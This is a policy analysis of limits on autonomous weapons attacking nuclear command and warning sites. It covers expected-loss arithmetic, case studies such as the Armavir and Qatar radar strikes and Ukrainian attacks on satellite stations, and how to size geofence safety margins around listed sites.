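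These conditions permit Russia to use nuclear weapons but do not commit it to doing so, and the doctrine makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use one of its principles. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the Armavir strike, although the 2020 doctrine, then in force, had a similar clause on infrastructure. But that strike hit a single radar, and an American strike on several would be a harder test of Russian restraint.

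The United States made a comparable threat in 2018 about attacks on its own command and warning systems, and its policy covers more than those attacks. According to Liang, the 2018 and 2022 posture reviews both left open using nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. The Department of Defense defines a strategic attack to include a "significant, high-consequence, non-nuclear attack that has strategic-level effect". Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told reporters in August that this declaratory policy had not changed, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

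Washington and Moscow each reserve the right to respond with nuclear weapons to some attacks that the other could carry out with conventional weapons. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) warn in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* that Chinese or Russian operations against vulnerable American command systems could also cause inadvertent escalation, which gives the United States its own reason to want a shared rule.

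### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows what the two camps disagree about. Let q be the probability of nuclear war if a state does not strike the adversary's command and warning systems, and D the damage it would then suffer. Suppose that a strike would cut the damage by a fraction f but add p to the probability of war. Without the strike the expected loss is q × D. With it, the expected loss is (q + p) × (1 − f) × D. The strike lowers the expected loss only if

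p < q × f / (1 − f).

In a hypothetical war that would kill 100 million people in the attacker's country, a 10 per cent probability of war without a strike (q) gives an expected loss of 10 million deaths. Suppose a strike would cut the deaths in such a war by 20 per cent, to 80 million. It would then lower the expected loss only if it raised the probability of war (p) by less than 2.5 percentage points, because 12.5 per cent of 80 million is also 10 million. A strike that added one point would reduce the expected loss to 8.8 million, and one that added five points would raise it to 12 million.

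The table gives the largest increase in the probability of war, in percentage points, that a strike could cause and still break even.

| Probability of war without the strike (q) | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 50% | f = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 10 | 40 | Any increase |

The limit rises in proportion to q, and much faster than f does. Early in a conventional war, when nuclear use is still unlikely, even a strike that halved the damage could add only about one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war before exceeding the limit. If nuclear war already looks nearly 50% likely and the strike would prevent most of the damage, the calculation favours striking even if that makes nuclear war certain. Lieber and Press's work gives reasons to think f could be high. Acton thinks it is low, and Talmadge's work gives reasons to fear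 a high p.

Nobody knows these numbers. If q is 10 per cent and an analyst can say only that f lies between 10 and 50 per cent, the limit could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10 percentage points. The probability p is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the response of frightened leaders to one particular attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) observes that intelligence assessments cover adversaries' threats and decision-making, but not how adversaries would interact with American plans and choices. Estimating p requires assessing that interaction.

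The calculation is much clearer for accidents. When an autonomous weapon hits a warning radar by mistake, nobody follows up with an attack on the missiles, so the strike prevents no nuclear damage. Because f is zero, the limit is also zero, and any added risk has no offsetting benefit. Even a government with the most optimistic view of damage limitation has reason to keep its drones from hitting such a radar by mistake.

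Commanders may also want to destroy a dual-use radar for ordinary military reasons. Here too f is about zero, but the strike has a conventional benefit. If destroying the radar would save 10,000 of the attacker's people, and nuclear war would kill 100 million, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when the strike adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war after the Armavir strike doesn't show that the risk is below that, because even with a 1 in 10 risk, nuclear war would usually not follow a single strike.

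The model treats p and f as independent, although a strike large enough to prevent much damage would probably also be the most alarming. It treats nuclear war as a single event of fixed size, although an attack on command systems could turn a limited exchange into an unlimited one. It includes only the attacker's losses. It also covers one strike in isolation, although a standing policy of planning such strikes changes q long before any war. On Narang's argument, the policy lowers q by making adversaries cautious, while Arms Control Association analysts think it raises q by encouraging them to launch sooner in a crisis.

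### Middle courses

A government can compromise between sparing all of an adversary's nuclear command and warning sites and sparing none. The compromise that gives up the least military advantage bans autonomous attacks on these sites but allows a person to order an attack on a particular one. Autonomous weapons would carry the sites on a no-strike list, while crewed aircraft and missile units would treat them as restricted targets that need approval from a senior commander or the political leadership. This prevents accidental strikes, where the case for restraint is clearest, and leaves a person to judge the risk of each deliberate attack at the time. The main drawback arises where jamming is so heavy that only an autonomous weapon could get through, because the rule would then protect a site that commanders had decided to attack.

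Another compromise spares warning sites but not launchers. With its radars working, an adversary could see that no missiles were following the conventional attack, the reassurance it would need most in the first hour. But it would also see its own missiles being destroyed one by one, and might fire some before losing them, even with perfect warning. Damage-limitation planners would dislike this too, because intact radars give the adversary time to launch. Blair and colleagues' posture is nearly the opposite, sparing launchers but leaving command posts exposed. The adversary's missiles would then be safe, but it would fear losing the ability to order their use. A limit meant to calm both fears has to cover both launchers and command posts.

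A state could also spare everything until the adversary uses a nuclear weapon. The table gives some support for this, because q would jump at that moment. With f at 20 per cent, a rise in q from 1 to 40 per cent moves the limit from a quarter of a point to ten points. But by then the adversary would probably have dispersed its missiles and moved its leaders, which would have lowered f. The first nuclear use might also be a single weapon meant to force a ceasefire, and attacking the command system could then cause the general war that the attack was supposed to limit.

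That last problem would grow if the Pentagon shifts towards limited nuclear options. Colby wants options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation". A limited nuclear war can stay limited only if each side believes that the rest of its arsenal is safe and that its leaders can still control it. Such a strategy therefore seems to need more protection for command posts after nuclear use than damage limitation would allow. Whatever the trigger for lifting the limit, someone would have to lift it on weapons already in the field, which would be difficult.

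A government could combine these courses by barring autonomous weapons from nuclear-related sites throughout a war and restricting crewed attacks on them until nuclear weapons are used. This policy would be easier to defend than a blanket promise because planners would give up only the attacks that gain them least.

### Whether a limit on autonomous weapons alone reassures anyone

If the United States barred its drones from Russian command posts but left its bombers and missiles free to attack them, Russian planners would have little reason to feel safer. The Russian Foreign Ministry text lists unmanned combat vehicles among the military risks that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter, alongside high-precision non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and missile defences. A limit on drones would leave the other risks in place, and the most dangerous disarming attack would probably rely on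 fast missiles that arrive together.

Barring autonomous weapons from nuclear-related sites would reassure an adversary more if those weapons made up most of the force that could reach the sites. If cheap drones become the main way to search a wide area for mobile launchers, barring them would take away a real capability. Today's small drones could damage an exposed radar but could do little to a hardened missile silo, so excluding them would reassure an adversary more about its warning systems than about its silo-based missiles.

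Most of the benefit goes to the state that adopts the limit, because the limit lowers the chance that its own weapon will start a crisis by mistake. This works even if the adversary has never heard of the limit or doesn't believe it. Announcing the limit would make a mistaken strike easier to explain, but if Russian officers come to believe that American drones cannot hit a warning radar by accident, they will take a hit by a malfunctioning drone for a deliberate attack.

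A government that bars autonomous weapons from attacking an adversary's nuclear command systems, but still allows its crewed forces to do so, should describe the ban as a safeguard against accidents and admit that it can fail. If the government claimed to have given up such attacks altogether, the first crewed strike would discredit that claim and any other limits it had announced.

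## Deciding which radars, command links and bases count as nuclear-related

A government that bars its autonomous weapons from nuclear-related sites must tell its planners which sites those are. Missile silos are easy to classify, but a satellite station that carries television, army orders and perhaps missile warnings is much harder. If planners leave the station off the no-strike list, a drone may disable part of the adversary's warning system, but if they list every such station, the adversary's army can communicate freely through them throughout the war.

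### Four tests

A planner can sort most sites by working out what each one does for nuclear forces, whether it also supports conventional fighting, what the adversary would lose if it were attacked and for how long, and how the adversary would probably interpret the attack.

The first test is whether a site has a nuclear function, because a site without one needs no further testing. A site has one if it helps to detect a nuclear attack, carries orders to nuclear forces, or houses them. A site's official label is a poor guide to its function. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian SOF drones hit two Russian air defense radars in Voronezh region* describes one of the targets, a P-14F Lena, as an "early warning radar", but the Lena watched the airspace around a Russian air base and helped to defend against Ukrainian drones. The Nebo-U, another radar that Ukraine has attacked, is also an air-defence radar, although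 Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian military strikes million-dollar Russian radar in Krasnodar Krai, General Staff claim* says that it can track ballistic missiles as well as aircraft.

The appearance of equipment can also mislead. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a large white dome at the US naval base in Bahrain, and early claims identified the target as a missile-defence radar. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that later satellite images pointed to communications terminals, which often use the same kind of dome.

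For the test of conventional use, the planner estimates how much her own forces would gain in the current war if a site stopped working, which is the advantage they give up by sparing it. A radar that cues the interceptors shooting down her missiles scores high, while one that could in theory detect a missile on an unusual path scores low.

Judging the loss requires knowing what the adversary could no longer do, what could replace the site, and how soon. Ukrainska Pravda's *Striking satellite control centres* (2026) reports that Israel destroyed the fixed control post for Iran's Khayyam satellite in March 2026, but Iran kept control of the satellite through vehicle-mounted equipment. Large radars have no such substitute. TWZ notes that a grenade-sized charge can disable one for a very long time and that a replacement takes years.

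How the adversary would probably interpret an attack depends on who attacked, whether that attacker could exploit the resulting gap, what else was attacked that week, and what the adversary has said would justify nuclear use. The evidence here is the weakest of the four, so a reassuring guess about how the adversary would react should not be enough to take a site off the list.

The danger of attacking a site depends on what nuclear capability its owner would lose and how the owner would likely interpret the attack. The site's conventional military use determines how much an attacker gives up by sparing it. Sites that are dangerous to attack and have little conventional use go on the no-strike list with little argument. When the danger and the conventional use are both high, the decision depends on how "nuclear-related" is defined. A narrow definition covers a site only if its main job is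 nuclear warning, nuclear command or basing nuclear forces. A broad definition covers any site that nuclear forces rely on to detect an attack, receive orders or operate, whatever else the site does.

### Armavir and Orsk

A drone attack on the radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, began on 22 May 2024. A few days later, a Ukrainian military intelligence official told RFE/RL that one of the agency's drones had flown 1,800 kilometres to attack another radar at Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan. Both sites have Voronezh radars, Russia's modern missile-warning radars.

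Armavir has two of these radars, with a stated range of up to 6,000 kilometres. Their fixed antennas mainly face the Balkans, the Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, according to an analysis reported in Ukrinform's *Satellite images show scale of destruction following strike*. An American submarine could launch a nuclear missile from the Mediterranean, so Armavir has a direct nuclear function. That function is also long-standing, since the site replaced Soviet-era radars in Ukraine whose data Russia stopped using in 2008 (Liang 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*).

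Kyiv defended the attacks by saying that Russia was using the radars in the war. An intelligence source told Reuters that the two sites monitored Ukrainian forces in the south, and another official told The Washington Post that Russia used them to watch for drones and missiles. Ukraine had just begun firing ATACMS, American ballistic missiles with a range of 300 kilometres, at targets in occupied Crimea, so Russian missile warning mattered to it.

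A rough calculation shows how far that argument holds. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides whatever is low and distant. A radar at ground level can detect an object at distance d only if the object is higher than about

h = d² / 2R,

where R is 8,500 kilometres, the Earth's radius plus a third to allow for the bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. Central Crimea is about 540 kilometres from Armavir, which gives a minimum height of 17 kilometres. Attack drones fly far below that. A ballistic missile climbs above it, so the radar might detect an ATACMS in part of its flight.

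Acton published a more careful version of this analysis and found that Armavir could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and drones or aircraft only in unlikely conditions. He thought Orsk, which faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China, was even less likely to have played a meaningful role in the war. An American official also told the Post that the sites had not supported Russia's war. Kyiv therefore has a weak case for Armavir and almost none for Orsk.

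The strike at Armavir caused a real loss of radar coverage, but nobody outside Russia has established how long it lasted. TWZ's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one radar and that photographs from the ground showed severe damage to both buildings. It also notes that where radars overlap, operators can check an alarm from one against another, so losing one makes a false alarm harder to dismiss. At Orsk, satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

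How Moscow interpreted the attacks is known only from officials' public statements. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that Washington had known about the Armavir attack or even directed it. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent the strikes and warned of an "asymmetrical response". American officials were worried enough to raise the matter formally with Ukraine. The attacks came in the same month as a Russian exercise with tactical nuclear weapons, and in a week when the White House was considering whether to let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia.

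Both sites belong on a no-strike list under either definition. Two attempts on south-facing radars within a week also gave Moscow more reason to suspect a plan than a single attempt would have. But a geofence on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the attacks. Ukrainian sources defended the choice of targets, so somebody evidently chose them, and a drone sent to fixed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon.

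An attack a month earlier is less clear-cut. In April 2024 a Ukrainian drone reportedly targeted the Container radar in Mordovia, which can detect targets up to 3,000 kilometres away and which the Russian Defence Ministry counts as part of its air and space attack warning system, according to Kyiv Independent. Container is also useful in a conventional air war, because it bounces its signals off the upper atmosphere and can pick up aircraft far beyond the horizon that limits Armavir. Russia said it shot the drone down, while a Telegram channel that claims sources in the Russian security services said the radar was out of action, Newsweek reported.

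### The radar in Qatar

Iran's attack on the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar came closest to the case Acton had described in connection with Fylingdales, where an enemy has an ordinary military reason to hit a strategic warning radar. TWZ dates the hit to the first day of the war, 28 February 2026. The Aviationist (2026), writing in April, puts it in the previous month but gives no day. Satellite imagery published on 3 March showed debris from a damaged antenna face and water from firefighting, so the hit came no later than that day. TWZ's date is better because it is more specific and fits the heavy Iranian fire on Qatar on 28 February.

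Qatar owns the radar, which it bought through a US government sale approved in 2013, in a package worth about $1.1 billion. Some outlets call the site American-operated, but The Aviationist says only that it is reasonable to assume Qatari and American personnel both work there. The article places the radar at Al Udeid air base, but it also reproduces a social media post whose coordinates are about 65 kilometres north of the runway. A planner who used the base's position would have drawn the geofence around the wrong place.

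The radar in Qatar is less important for detecting a nuclear attack than related radars elsewhere. The United States uses those at home and in Greenland for that purpose, as does Britain at Fylingdales. TWZ describes the Qatari radar as a core part of the regional shield against missiles and, in the American government's view, a key element of a global missile-defence network. But missiles fired at the United States from Russian or Chinese silos would pass over the Arctic, far from Qatar. Without the radar, Washington would lose little warning of an attack on its own territory but a good deal of warning of missiles from Iran or Yemen.

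The radar was extremely useful in the conventional war. With a reported range of 5,000 kilometres, it gave the defenders early notice of the missiles Iran was firing. Iran also attacked several of the smaller AN/TPY-2 radars that guide THAAD interceptors, and appears to have destroyed one in Jordan. Those strikes made it clear that Iran was trying to get its missiles through, and it had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. At least one of the larger radar's three faces was damaged, and by April no official had said whether it still worked.

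Under the narrow definition, the Qatari radar is an ordinary target. The broad definition covers it only because it feeds a wider warning network, and sparing it would have put Iran at a serious military disadvantage. Fylingdales would not be an ordinary target in a war between Russia and NATO, because it watches a route that Russian missiles would take and Russia could exploit the gap left by its loss. A weapon that recognised the AN/FPS-132 by its shape would treat both radars alike, which is another reason to list such sites by coordinates.

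### Satellite ground stations

Later attacks on Russia's warning system mostly hit the links behind the radars. By September 2026, Russia had hung anti-drone nets over its Voronezh radar near Kaliningrad. Analysts quoted that month in InternetUA's *Бояться українських дронів* (2026) named only one of the ten Voronezh radars, the one near Armavir, as damaged. Ukraine had by then turned to attacking satellite stations.

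A ground station steers satellites and exchanges data with them through large dishes. Ukrainska Pravda reports that such centres handle military and government communications, intelligence and missile-warning data, and that Russia has used its inherited Soviet network for purposes ranging from Olympic broadcasts to command of its nuclear forces. In June 2026 Ukrainian drones attacked the Dubna centre north of Moscow, a station in the Vladimir region, a General Staff communications hub at Beloomut, and Meshcherino-1, which receives images from reconnaissance satellites.

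These four sites serve different purposes. Meshcherino-1 helps Russia find targets in Ukraine, so it is an ordinary military target. Dubna belongs to a state company that carries television. After the first attack, the company said that broadcasting and communications continued, according to Deccan Herald's *Ukraine's military strikes Russian satellite communications site in Moscow region*. President Volodymyr Zelensky justified a second strike on Dubna by saying that Russia used it for reconnaissance and coordinating its troops, as Radio Svoboda's *Зеленський підтвердив повторне ураження центру космічного зв’язку в Московській області РФ* reports. PBS could not verify the Ukrainian account of the strikes on Dubna and the Vladimir station.

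Dubna also carried a direct line between the Kremlin and the White House after the 1980 Olympics, according to Shorouk News' *أوكرانيا تهاجم مركز اتصالات الأقمار الصناعية الروسي*. None of the four tests covers a hotline, and it doesn't support nuclear forces, but a government that has just lost a radar may need it within the hour. Planners should put any station that still carries one on the no-strike list.

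Beloomut is the strongest candidate for nuclear-related status. Nasha Niva, apparently describing this site, says it carries encrypted traffic for the highest level of military command. Ukraine's General Staff called it the most powerful hub of its kind in central Russia and claimed hits on the main technical building, large antennas and a tower, according to *General Staff confirms strike on Russian Armed Forces Space Communications Centre* (2026). This traffic presumably includes orders for the war in Ukraine, so Kyiv had a conventional military reason to attack.

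According to Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas bruņotie spēki paralizējuši Krievijas raķešu uzbrukuma brīdināšanas sistēmu* (2026), the Telegram channel behind the Container claim said that the June strikes had cut the lines of two missile-warning command posts, the main one at Solnechnogorsk and a reserve at Kolomna. It also reported the loss of their channels to the warning radars and of the link that alerts the Kremlin. If so, the strikes would have harmed Russian missile warning more than the Armavir strike did. But no independent evidence supports the claim, and the channel's Container report was also disputed. Ukrainska Pravda's experts expected disruption rather than paralysis, because Russia also has mobile stations and others in Siberia and abroad, and satellites can run by themselves for some time.

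Some people read the strikes as an attack on Russia's nuclear deterrent. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian reserve officer, said on the radio that without its communications centres Russia would lack early warning and would struggle to command its intercontinental missiles. *Офицер ВСУ*, an article on PolitNavigator, a pro-Russian site with an obvious interest in causing alarm, presented his remarks alongside a Russian activist's claim that foreign states were using Ukraine to weaken Russia before a larger war with Europe. Neither man spoke for a government, but a casual remark by one side's officer can still suggest the worst interpretation to the other side.

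The June strikes show a weakness in judging each site separately. Each station had backups, so a planner could reasonably have classed it as an ordinary target, but four attacks in about a week could still disable enough stations to matter. A military staff can keep count and stop after the second hit, but autonomous weapons that cannot communicate have no way to count each other's strikes. Planners therefore have to decide in advance which stations make up the minimum the adversary needs and bar the weapons from attacking them from the start.

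### The Pakistani air bases in May 2025

India's strikes on Pakistan differ from the radar attacks because both countries had nuclear weapons. Early on 10 May 2025, after three days of fighting, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Another was at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts believe Pakistan may store warheads.

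Nur Khan is a transport base and home to Pakistan's refuelling aircraft, so India had a clear military reason to hit it. India did not attack the headquarters, and the known damage to the base did not impair Pakistan's control of its nuclear weapons. The danger was in how Pakistan might interpret the strike. A former American official told The New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the destruction of its nuclear command, and that the strike could have looked like a warning that India could do it. That day Pakistan said that the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use, would meet. The defence minister then denied that it had met. A ceasefire followed within hours.

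Rumours spread that India had also hit the Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. A 1988 agreement bars the two governments from attacking each other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material but not command posts, so India could strike beside a command post without breaking the agreement.

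The headquarters clearly meets the narrow definition, since its job is managing nuclear weapons and India would lose little in a conventional war by sparing it. The air base does not. Nobody has shown that Pakistan's nuclear forces depend on Nur Khan, so the broad definition also excludes it unless such evidence appears. The strike caused alarm because the base is close to the headquarters, and planners can address that by drawing a wider zone around the headquarters. The missiles that hit Nur Khan went where India aimed them. But Pakistan had also reported shooting down dozens of Indian loitering munitions earlier that week, and one searching for radars over Rawalpindi could have come down inside the zone.

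### Transmitters, shared command posts and submarine bases

Seawater blocks most radio signals, so navies reach submerged submarines with very low frequency transmitters, whose waves penetrate some metres below the surface. The antennas cover square kilometres, and each navy has only a few. Russia's station at Vileyka, in Belarus, serves submarines in distant oceans. These transmitters send orders both to submarines that carry nuclear missiles and to attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines.

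Missile submarines depend more than attack submarines on transmitters that can reach them underwater. An attack submarine can usually come up, raise a mast and use a satellite, but a missile submarine survives by staying hidden, so its crew would much rather keep listening at depth. Destroying a transmitter would therefore somewhat delay orders to the adversary's attack submarines but could cut off its nuclear-armed missile submarines. The United States and Russia have aircraft that can transmit instead, but these need bases and cannot stay in the air indefinitely. Transmitters belong on the no-strike list even though the narrow definition, read strictly, excludes them.

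Command posts are harder to classify because the best conventional target may also be the most dangerous one to hit. A bunker built only for nuclear orders is an easy case, since an attacker would give up almost nothing in a conventional war by sparing it. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives Secret Nuclear Bunker Built to Launch Retaliatory Strike* reports that Russia is modernising one in the Urals that is linked to its Cold War "Dead Hand" retaliation system. But a General Staff headquarters that directs armies and also passes on nuclear orders is among the first places an attacker would want to hit. Reserve posts need the same status as main ones. If a list protected Solnechnogorsk but left out its reserve at Kolomna, an attacker could knock out the reserve first, leaving Russian officers to defend their only remaining post.

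A submarine base is harder to classify when missile submarines share it with attack submarines. France keeps its missile submarines at Île Longue, near Brest, and its attack submarines at Toulon on the Mediterranean, so Île Longue is almost entirely a nuclear base. Britain bases both kinds at Faslane in Scotland, and Russia does the same at Vilyuchinsk on the Pacific. An American commander would want to destroy the attack submarines at Vilyuchinsk before they sailed, but the strike might also destroy missile submarines at the next pier. Britain and France each try to keep at least one missile submarine at sea, so a raid on either country's base would not disarm that country, but it could destroy much of the rest of its nuclear force.

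A planner could list only the missile submarines' berths and the warhead store at a shared base, leaving the rest open to attack. That may work for a missile with a chosen aim point, but it works badly for an autonomous weapon that searches for submarines, because the weapon would have to tell missile submarines from others with similar hulls, possibly under a roof or netting. For such weapons, the whole harbour should count as nuclear-related.

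Widening the definition to cover factories would go too far. According to UNITED24 Media, the Votkinsk plant, which Ukraine attacked with cruise missiles on 21 February, makes Russia's Yars and Bulava nuclear missiles but also the Iskander missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. UNN's *Ukrainian Armed Forces strike on Russia’s missile disposal center* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine struck a missile-disposal centre that also helped to maintain the old R-36M nuclear missiles. Neither attack touched a missile that was ready to fire. These losses build up over months or years, so they give a government no reason to launch immediately. Sparing Votkinsk would protect the production of weapons that Russia uses daily against Ukrainian cities.

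### Reading the absence of nuclear use

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attack at Armavir, nor did the United States after the attack in Qatar. This is evidence against the simplest fear, that damage to a strategic radar almost automatically triggers a nuclear response.

In Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia's War on Ukraine*, Acton says the Armavir strike would probably not lead to further escalation, let alone nuclear war, but was still a bad idea because the probability of escalation must be multiplied by its consequences. A peaceful outcome therefore does not refute his argument.

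The number of cases is also far too small to measure the risk. If every strike carried the same independent probability p of nuclear use, the chance of seeing none after n strikes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Armavir, Orsk and Qatar count as three strikes, so even if the risk per strike were one in five, there would be a 51 per cent chance of no nuclear use. An analyst would need about 30,000 strikes without nuclear use to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, the level at which the expected deaths from nuclear use would equal the lives saved by a radar strike that saved 10,000 people.

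The cases also differ from the one that worries planners most, a war between Russia and NATO, in which the attacker could follow up with a disarming strike and several sensors might fail in one night. Ukraine and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither could have used the gap in radar coverage to disarm its enemy. Russia could see that danger only by imagining that Washington was behind the attack, while Washington was telling Kyiv of its concern. India does have nuclear weapons, so its strikes come closer, but they left Pakistan's command system working and the fighting stopped the same day.

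Nuclear use is also the only outcome that outsiders would certainly notice. Russia may have changed its alert levels, given commanders more authority to launch, or become less confident in the warnings it still receives, without any of this becoming public. Any of these changes would raise the risk in the next crisis.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The case for the narrow definition is that a government could keep to it. The list would be short and would restrict commanders little in a conventional war, so they would have few reasons to press to drop it. It would also give the adversary less reason to move army headquarters into nuclear bunkers for protection.

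The narrow definition is weak because it protects the sites a conventional campaign has least reason to hit. States sometimes attack these sites anyway, as at Armavir, and an autonomous weapon searching for radars may hit one by accident. But the misreading that Acton fears usually begins with a strike on a dual-use site for ordinary military reasons, and the narrow definition does not protect those sites.

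A government can reasonably apply the narrow list to all its forces and the broad list to its autonomous weapons. The broad list would then mainly prevent attacks that no person had chosen. It would be a greater handicap for a country like Ukraine, which has few other ways to strike deep inside Russia, if its long-range drones begin to pick their own targets.

The verdicts in the table below follow the definitions strictly, without the exceptions argued for above. The last column lists what the attacker gives up if none of its weapons may hit the site.

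| Site | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Military cost of sparing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armavir radars | Listed | Listed | Low: Russia might detect some missiles fired at Crimea |
| Orsk radar | Listed | Listed | Almost none for Ukraine |
| Container radar, Mordovia | Not listed | Listed | Moderate: it can detect aircraft at long range |
| AN/FPS-132, Qatar | Not listed | Listed | High for Iran: earlier warning of its missiles |
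| Missile-warning command posts, Solnechnogorsk and Kolomna | Listed | Listed | Low |
| Beloomut communications hub | Not listed | Listed | High: it carries orders for the conventional war |
| Dubna satellite centre | Not listed | Not listed, unless it carries nuclear warnings or orders | Moderate, if the army uses it as Ukraine says |
| Strategic Plans Division headquarters, Rawalpindi | Listed | Listed | Low |
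| Nur Khan air base | Not listed | Not listed, though a zone around the headquarters may reach it | High: transport and refuelling aircraft |
| Vileyka submarine transmitter | Not listed | Listed | Moderate: attack submarines receive orders sooner |
| Headquarters shared by nuclear and conventional forces | Not listed | Listed | Very high |
| Île Longue submarine base | Listed | Listed | Low |
| Faslane and Vilyuchinsk submarine bases | Not listed | Listed | High while attack submarines are in port |
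| Votkinsk missile plant | Not listed | Not listed | High: it makes missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine |

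## Drawing zones around fixed sites and covering forces that move

A planner who puts a radar on the no-strike list must also decide how much ground around it to close to autonomous weapons. If the zone is too small, a weapon that turns late or has a navigation error may still hit the radar. If it is too large, the adversary can shelter conventional forces inside it, and commanders may press to abolish it. Mobile missile launchers, bombers and submarines are harder to protect because they may leave the zone before a weapon arrives.

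### The parts of a safety margin

To set the margin around a fixed site, the planner adds several distances, starting with the distance from the site's centre to its edge. The planner then allows for possible small errors in the listed coordinates and in the weapon's estimate of its own position. Next come the distance the weapon flies in the second or two before its software responds to the boundary and the room it needs to turn. Finally, the planner adds the radius of the warhead's effects, since an explosion just outside the site can still throw fragments into an antenna.

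Civilian regulators already do most of this sum. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes a worked example for a fixed-wing drone. It allows 3 metres for satellite-navigation error, 3 metres for failing to hold position, 1 metre for map error, one second of flight before the operator reacts, and the radius of a turn:

r = v² / (g × tan φ),

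where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary gets one turning radius closer before it is flying parallel to it. At 30 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees the margin comes to 196 metres, of which the turn takes 159. EASA's guidance does not cover drones that carry weapons, so it has no term for a warhead.

The table applies the same method to two invented weapons, a drone and a missile, attacking targets near a large radar. The drone flies at 50 m/s (180 km/h) and banks at 30 degrees. The missile flies at 250 m/s and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 2 g, so its turning radius is v² / (2g). Both take two seconds to react.

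| Part of the margin | Drone at 50 m/s | Missile at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Site, from centre to edge | 500 m | 500 m |
| Error in the site's coordinates | 50 m | 50 m |
| Weapon's navigation error | 200 m | 200 m |
| Distance flown before reacting | 100 m | 500 m |
| Turning radius | 440 m | 3,190 m |
| Radius of the warhead's effects | 100 m | 500 m |
| Total | 1,390 m, or about 1.4 km | 4,940 m, or about 5 km |

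The figures for the site, the errors and the warheads are assumptions. The navigation error is far larger than EASA's 3 metres because an enemy would probably be jamming the satellite signals, and spoofing could produce an error larger than any practical margin. Adding the two position errors is cautious, since both are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction. Statisticians would usually combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 206 metres instead of 250, but the 44-metre difference is too small to justify the less cautious method.

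Speed affects the margin much more than navigation error does. The turning radius grows with the square of the speed, so the turn accounts for about a third of the drone's margin and nearly two thirds of the missile's. Halving the missile's navigation error would cut its margin by 100 metres, while halving its speed would cut it by about 2.6 kilometres.

Wind also adds to the margin. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026), a paper on keeping aircraft away from bad weather, uses the same turning formula but with ground speed. A 15 m/s tailwind raises the drone's ground speed to 65 m/s, which increases the turn allowance to about 750 metres and the whole margin to about 1.7 kilometres.

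A margin that leaves time for a person to intervene has to be even larger. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allows 20 seconds for a decision, which requires a buffer of 2,572 metres at the top speed it considers, 128.6 m/s. In 20 seconds, the 50 m/s drone would travel 1 kilometre instead of 100 metres, so its margin would grow to about 2.3 kilometres.

The aircraft must also be working properly to turn. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists bad weather, satellite-navigation failures, imprecise boundaries and malfunctioning actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces, among the causes of incursions. Cutting the engine is a poor remedy because a fixed-wing drone can keep gliding. In EASA's example, one that loses power at a height of about 150 metres can glide for 3 kilometres. If its control surfaces lock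 in a position that prevents gliding, it comes down within a distance roughly equal to its height.

Diving as a fallback would still be dangerous for a munition that loiters at 1,000 metres. If it started to dive at the 1.4-kilometre boundary, it could land about 400 metres from the centre of the radar site, inside the fence. A munition that dives at the first sign of a fault needs a margin of about 1.95 kilometres. One that first tries to turn, and dives only if that fails, needs about 2.4 kilometres, because it may use the full distance for both the turn and the dive. EASA also stacks its buffers, with an outer one for the crash.

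*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) tests another response in simulation. Drones flying at 5 to 50 m/s begin to descend when they enter a warning zone 1 kilometre deep, and all reach the ground exactly at the boundary. A real drone with a 200-metre position error could land up to 200 metres past the boundary, so this method needs an allowance for error too.

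Weapons need different margins, so planners would do better to store the outline of each site and let each weapon's software add its own margin. A single 5-kilometre circle would protect the radar from both the missile and the drone, but it would close about 78 square kilometres to the drone when closing 6 would be enough.

### No-entry and no-attack zones

A no-entry zone bars a weapon from flying into an area, while a no-attack zone only bars it from striking anything there. The weapon does not have to turn away from a no-attack zone, so the margin needs no allowance for reacting or turning. It falls to 850 metres for the drone and 1,250 metres for the missile. The missile's zone shrinks from about 77 square kilometres to 5, which strongly favours no-attack zones where fast missiles must pass close to a listed site.

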